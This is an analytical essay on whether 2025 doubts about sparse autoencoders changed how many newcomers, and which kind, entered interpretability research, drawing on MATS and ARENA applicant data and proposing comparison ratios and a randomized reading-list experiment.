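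Selection matters in interpretability too, because mentors could keep the field mathematical even if its applicants became less so. Among late-stage MATS applicants in summer 2026, the maths score was the strongest predictor of whether an interpretability mentor wanted someone. With other scores held equal, an applicant one standard deviation better at maths had about 3.2 times the odds of getting onto a mentor's list, compared with about 1.2 times for control and oversight. The estimate for interpretability is rough because its mentors listed only 41 people.

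The evidence best supports the possibility that similar newcomers ended up doing different projects. In winter 2023–24, Nanda took 30 people into his training phase and 10 into the research phase. For the winter 2026 cohort, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* lists about 32 training places and 8 research places. His capacity barely changed, but the projects he wanted were very different. We can't tell from this whether his applicants would have chosen the new projects themselves, or how many people he turned away.

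### What entrants say about their motives

Jay Bailey, who trained with Nanda in winter 2022–23, called the training "a great way for me to test my fit in the field". Nanda didn't select him for the research phase, but Bailey said the training helped him decide whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability long term. Itamar Pres, a trainee in summer 2023, became more confident in his intuitions and mathematics but also more sceptical, and he left keen to do more. In their accounts, neither trainee mentions hoping to understand a network completely.

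Rocket and colleagues published both statements in a report on their own programme, so the statements are probably more positive than average, and they predate the doubts. They suggest that some people came to try out research and get good training, which Nanda could still offer after he lost interest in sparse autoencoders. A newcomer with those motives would have had little reason to leave in 2025.

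Another applicant cared less about getting into one particular field. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes spending 31 hours on applications for summer 2024 and having nine interviews in one week. The applicant concluded that machine learning research relevant to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. People who apply this widely will often work on whatever the mentor who accepts them is doing. In summer 2026, only 40 of the 108 people who accepted a MATS offer went to their first-choice stream. The subject someone works on is therefore a poor guide to the subject they wanted.

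Some entrants were not new to AI safety. In the winter 2023–24 MATS program, 24% of participants said that without it they would most likely have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% said they would most likely have done it with a mentor. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 already worked in AI safety or had a fellowship in it.

### Other reasons for the numbers to move

AI safety was growing, and that alone could have brought more people to interpretability even if interpretability was becoming less attractive than other areas. ARENA's applications grew by about 54% from one course to the next, close to the one-year increase in MATS's summer applications. Since ARENA teaches several subjects, this looks more like general growth than a response to news about sparse autoencoders.

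Companies also attract newcomers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest when MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants which organisations interested them for a careers fair. Someone from MATS suggested that participants wanted to continue research in which those companies had leading teams. A commenter replied that people might also choose the research because they wanted to work at the companies. If so, a hiring round or an appeal like Amodei's could bring people into interpretability whatever they thought of its methods.

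Money affects both the number of applicants and the number of places. In winter 2023–24, MATS cut participants' pay from $40 an hour to $30, which let it take about 18 more people. For summer 2026, it advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing on a linguistics mailing list, and for winter 2027 it raised these to $19,200 and $24,000. Better pay and wider advertising bring in applicants who would not otherwise have considered the programme.

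Newcomers also had more alternatives to interpretability. MATS added governance mentors in 2024, and its tracks for winter 2027 include systems security and biosecurity. Students who would once have settled for interpretability could now choose the governance work they always preferred, so fewer might enter interpretability even if it had become no less attractive.

### A test that could identify an effect

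The simplest useful comparison would follow first choices in interpretability and in a comparison area such as AI control. If $I$ and $C$ are the numbers of newcomers who put each first, the relative change is

$$R = \frac{I_{\text{after}} / I_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}} / C_{\text{before}}}$$

Dividing interpretability's growth by the comparison area's growth removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a shorter application form. A ratio below 1 means interpretability grew more slowly than the comparison area.

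But $R$ would exaggerate the effect if people moved from one area to the other. Suppose interpretability and control each had 300 newcomers and would each have grown to 400 without the doubts, but 40 people switched from interpretability to control. The totals would be 360 and 440, which gives an $R$ of about 0.82 and suggests a loss of 18%. Interpretability would have lost only 10%, but $R$ would overstate the loss because the 40 people who switched also raised the total for control.

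A comparison within interpretability would rule out more of the other possible causes. Researchers could classify mentors by whether their 2024 descriptions centred on sparse autoencoders, then see whether those mentors lost applicants relative to other interpretability mentors. The classification would have to stay fixed because many mentors later changed their subject, perhaps in response to the same doubts. Applicants who switched between the two groups would still exaggerate the difference, so researchers would need to track individuals as well as totals. They would also need data from several application rounds before March 2025 to check that applications to both groups had been growing at similar rates.

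Finding out whether the number or kind of newcomers changed would require anonymous records from MATS that link repeat applicants and give each person's ranked choices, previous AI safety experience and education. The records would also have to cover Nanda's separate process. Workshop submissions would be a poor substitute because established researchers write papers too.

An experiment would be more convincing. Before applicants state their preferences, a programme could randomly give half of them a reading list from 2024 and the other half the same list plus later negative results about sparse autoencoders, such as Google DeepMind's account of why it gave them a lower priority. It could send the first group those results after they had answered. If 40% of the first group chose interpretability, the programme would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall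 to 30% in the second. MATS had enough applicants for this in 2026, while ARENA had slightly too few. Many applicants will already have heard of the negative results, so the programme should ask about this before giving out the lists.

The programme should also ask applicants for their reasons in their own words, and check a year later what they are working on. Raters who don't know which reading list each applicant received could then classify the projects by aim and method. If the negative results left first choices unchanged but led people to test simpler baselines, the doubts would have changed the work without reducing the number of people who wanted to do it.
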